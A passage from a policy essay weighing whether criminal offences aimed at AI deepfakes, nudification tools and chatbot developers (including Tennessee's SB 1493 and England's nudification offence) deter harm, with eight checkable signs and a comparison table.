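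The best-known American case was brought under older laws. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Investigators identified him within weeks, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A specific deepfake offence might have been easier to prove, but the jury may have accepted the defence's argument that the primary was not a real one because the national party had refused to recognise it.

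Campaign staff and consultants can be identified and have careers and clients to lose, so an offence might well deter them. It is unlikely to deter a foreign government or an anonymous supporter, and anyone who wants the video to circulate can get one of them to post it. A prosecution also comes too late to help, because the vote will be over before a court hears the case.

These are guesses, because no study has examined a closely similar offence. Nobody has a good way to count the votes that a fake changes, so a legislature could not tell whether harm had fallen. Free speech law is another obstacle in the United States, where a federal judge struck down a Californian civil ban on such fakes in August 2025.

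### Training a chatbot to do harm

Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493, introduced in December 2025, would have made it a Class A felony, punishable by at least 15 years in prison, for a developer to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide. LegiList's *SB 1493* shows that the bill also covered training AI to provide emotional support through open-ended conversations. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* lists eight prohibited practices, including training a system to act as a companion.

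Critics objected to that breadth. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) accepted that the clauses on suicide and homicide were uncontroversial but argued that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of almost every major chatbot.

Legislators then replaced the bill's whole text with a requirement for a study. The amended bill passed the Senate 27–0 and the House 88–0 on 23 April 2026, and the governor signed it on 22 May, according to FastDemocracy. TACIR, the state commission that must carry out the study, schedules the final report for January 2027 in its *Research Plan* (2026).

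The original felony's suicide clause had a basic flaw that critics mentioned less often. It applied only to developers who knowingly trained a system to encourage suicide, which no ordinary company does. TACIR points out that even developers do not always know how a chatbot will respond, and that safeguards can fail on their own or because a user gets around them. The clause would therefore have missed the failures that prompted the bill. A separate clause on emotional support would have applied to products working as intended.

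LegiList's *SB 1815* describes another Tennessee bill that avoided the first problem. It would have punished owners who negligently left a system available when they should have known that it could encourage suicide. In March 2026 the legislature placed the bill "behind the budget", meaning it would wait until lawmakers had settled the state's spending. It went no further.

The closest tested law to a developer offence is FOSTA, which targeted website operators and was hardly used by federal prosecutors. They would probably use a developer offence just as rarely, but it could change behaviour faster than any other offence in this group. A handful of large companies run the most popular chatbots, and all of them have lawyers who read new statutes. These companies might overreact by withdrawing from the state, as Pornhub did over age checks, or by making their chatbots refuse to talk to distressed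 people at all.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because a large AI company does not want its product to encourage suicide and has too much at stake in the United States to leave. The site operators FOSTA targeted knew what their sites were for and moved abroad to keep their business. A large AI company may only need a stronger reason to spend money on prevention. But a small firm abroad can offer companion chatbots, and a user can run one at home. I expect the offence would change the largest products and some users would move to less careful ones. I can't predict its effect on suicides.

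### Whether to pass an offence that deters few people

An offence can be worth having even if it deters hardly anyone. It may close a gap in the law, as Italy's did for adult victims. *How Iowa's "Revenge Porn" and AI-Generated Porn Laws Disproportionately Harm Women* (Arkfeld, 2026) describes how a gap can remain even when a law seems to cover the conduct. Harassment in Iowa must be directed at the victim, and offenders often post images through a website whose operator can say it did not know the victim had not consented. Prosecutors may then be unable to charge either the offender or the operator. A consent-based offence would remove the requirement that the conduct be directed at the victim.

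An offence also gives police search powers, which they needed to seize the celebrity deepfake sites, and gives victims recognition. It may help parents and teachers tell teenagers that making a fake nude is not a joke, though nobody has tested that.

The most practical argument against new offences is that investigators have limited capacity. If they can handle only so many cases a year, as the flat number of English image charges may indicate, each charge under a new offence will replace a charge under an old one, although the mix of charges might be better.

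Offences that cover tools or training carry a serious risk of overreach, because the same model can produce a medical illustration or a fake nude. The Act reduces that risk by giving suppliers a defence if they took reasonable steps, but they must prove that they did. Small developers of free software may find this harder than large companies.

The argument that offences crowd out better remedies is weaker than it first appears. Civil claims, duties on platforms and support for victims can all do things that a prosecution cannot. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI for damages over fake images of her in a bikini that someone made with Grok. Associated Press' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) reports that she wants a precedent making companies liable for the design of their AI systems. She can sue xAI without finding out who typed the request.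 In September 2026 the government announced that it would require technology companies to prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices and platforms, according to DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). If this works, it will stop some images before anyone has to investigate.

Yet lawmakers often pass these measures together. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the tool offence alongside court orders to delete images and a 48-hour removal duty for platforms. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Women and Equalities Committee hears from ministers on intimate image abuse* shows that groups campaigning for new offences also ask for easier civil claims, better sex education, money for specialist services and a dedicated regulator. Tennessee only mildly supports the crowding-out argument, because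 a bill requiring developers to write safety plans and report incidents failed there, but the felony did not pass either.

I think a government should pass an offence that closes a demonstrable gap in the law even if it expects little deterrence, provided it does not claim that the offence will protect people. I see a much weaker case for raising the maximum sentence for conduct that is already a serious crime.

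### Signs that can be checked in advance

Before a law takes effect, anyone can check eight signs of whether it will be more than symbolic. These signs are based on studies of older offences, which support some of them much more strongly than others. Nobody has tested the list against the results of past laws.

A gap in existing law is the easiest sign to check. Legislators can ask prosecutors for cases they dropped because no offence covered the conduct. If prosecutors cannot produce any, the new offence will mostly duplicate old ones, as FOSTA did.

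Whether police can identify suspects matters most for deterrence. To measure this, a police force can take 100 recent reports of the conduct and count the cases in which officers could name a suspect. In English intimate image cases, the figure is at least 61 out of 100. It may be close to zero for fakes that strangers make with a public chatbot.

Naming a suspect achieves little without funded investigators. In the #NotYourPorn survey, 65 per cent of victims who had gone to the police described problems with how officers gathered evidence. The test for a proposed offence is whether the budget pays for more detectives and faster examination of devices, because a general promise to prioritise the offence provides neither.

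Investigators also need data from platforms, and progress can be measured by the share of requests that companies answer and how many days they take. Korean police got answers to 58 per cent of their requests. Britain has strengthened reporting for one type of crime, child sexual abuse. Certain platforms must now register with the National Crime Agency and report the abuse they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*.

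Of the signs listed, only a removal remedy can reduce harm when police never identify anyone. One can test it by measuring the time between a victim's first request and the deletion of the image. Victims should not have to rely on the police for removal, because only 15 per cent of those in the #NotYourPorn survey who had reported the abuse said that officers took steps to get their images removed.

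Publicity has to reach the people likely to offend. Researchers can survey them before and after a campaign to find out whether they think the act is legal. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* describes people under 45 who actively consume pornography and hold misogynistic beliefs, which suggests that adverts on pornography sites would reach more of them than posters in police stations. The evidence for this sign is weak because the apparent success of Britain's booter adverts did not recur in other countries.

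Nobody will learn whether an AI offence prevented crime without a baseline survey before the law starts and a duty to publish results, though neither measure prevents crime itself. Counts of images are a poor substitute for the survey. DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains that each report to the Internet Watch Foundation refers to a web page, which may contain one image or many. The Foundation's count of AI images showing children under three rose from 5 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, and a single offender could account for a change of that size.

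### Two of the offences compared

The English nudification offence and the American AI Fraud Deterrence Act make a useful comparison, because they aim at different people in different ways.

| Sign | Nudification tools (England and Wales) | AI Fraud Deterrence Act (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Real gap in existing law | Yes, for suppliers | No, fraud is already a crime |
| Traceable suspects | Companies yes, anonymous operators no | Often not, because many are abroad |
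| Funded investigators | Police guidance, but no known new money | None, the bill raises penalties |
| Access to platform data | Weak for images of adults | Unchanged |
| Removal remedy | Yes, in the same Act | No |
| Publicity to likely offenders | News coverage, no known campaign | News coverage |
| Baseline survey | One police-commissioned survey | A national fraud survey in 2017 |
| Duty to publish results | None in the sections creating the offence | None known |

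On this evidence, the fraud bill would be largely symbolic. It meets none of the conditions that would raise a scammer's risk of arrest, and no one could tell whether it had worked, because the 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey measured several kinds of fraud and came before voice cloning was common. Congress could improve the bill by funding investigators or requiring banks to delay suspicious transfers, which would help fraud victims in roughly the way that removing images helps victims of image abuse.

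The nudification offence has better prospects, mainly because it covers suppliers whom older law did not reach and comes with a removal duty. The Home Office did not publish its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October 2026, more than fifteen weeks after the offence took effect. Scotland has not yet decided whether to create a similar offence. The Scottish Government's consultation *Protections in the justice system for women and girls*, which asked about nudify apps, closed on 31 August. If Scotland waits a year or two, researchers could compare victim numbers on either side of the border, provided someone starts counting in both places now.
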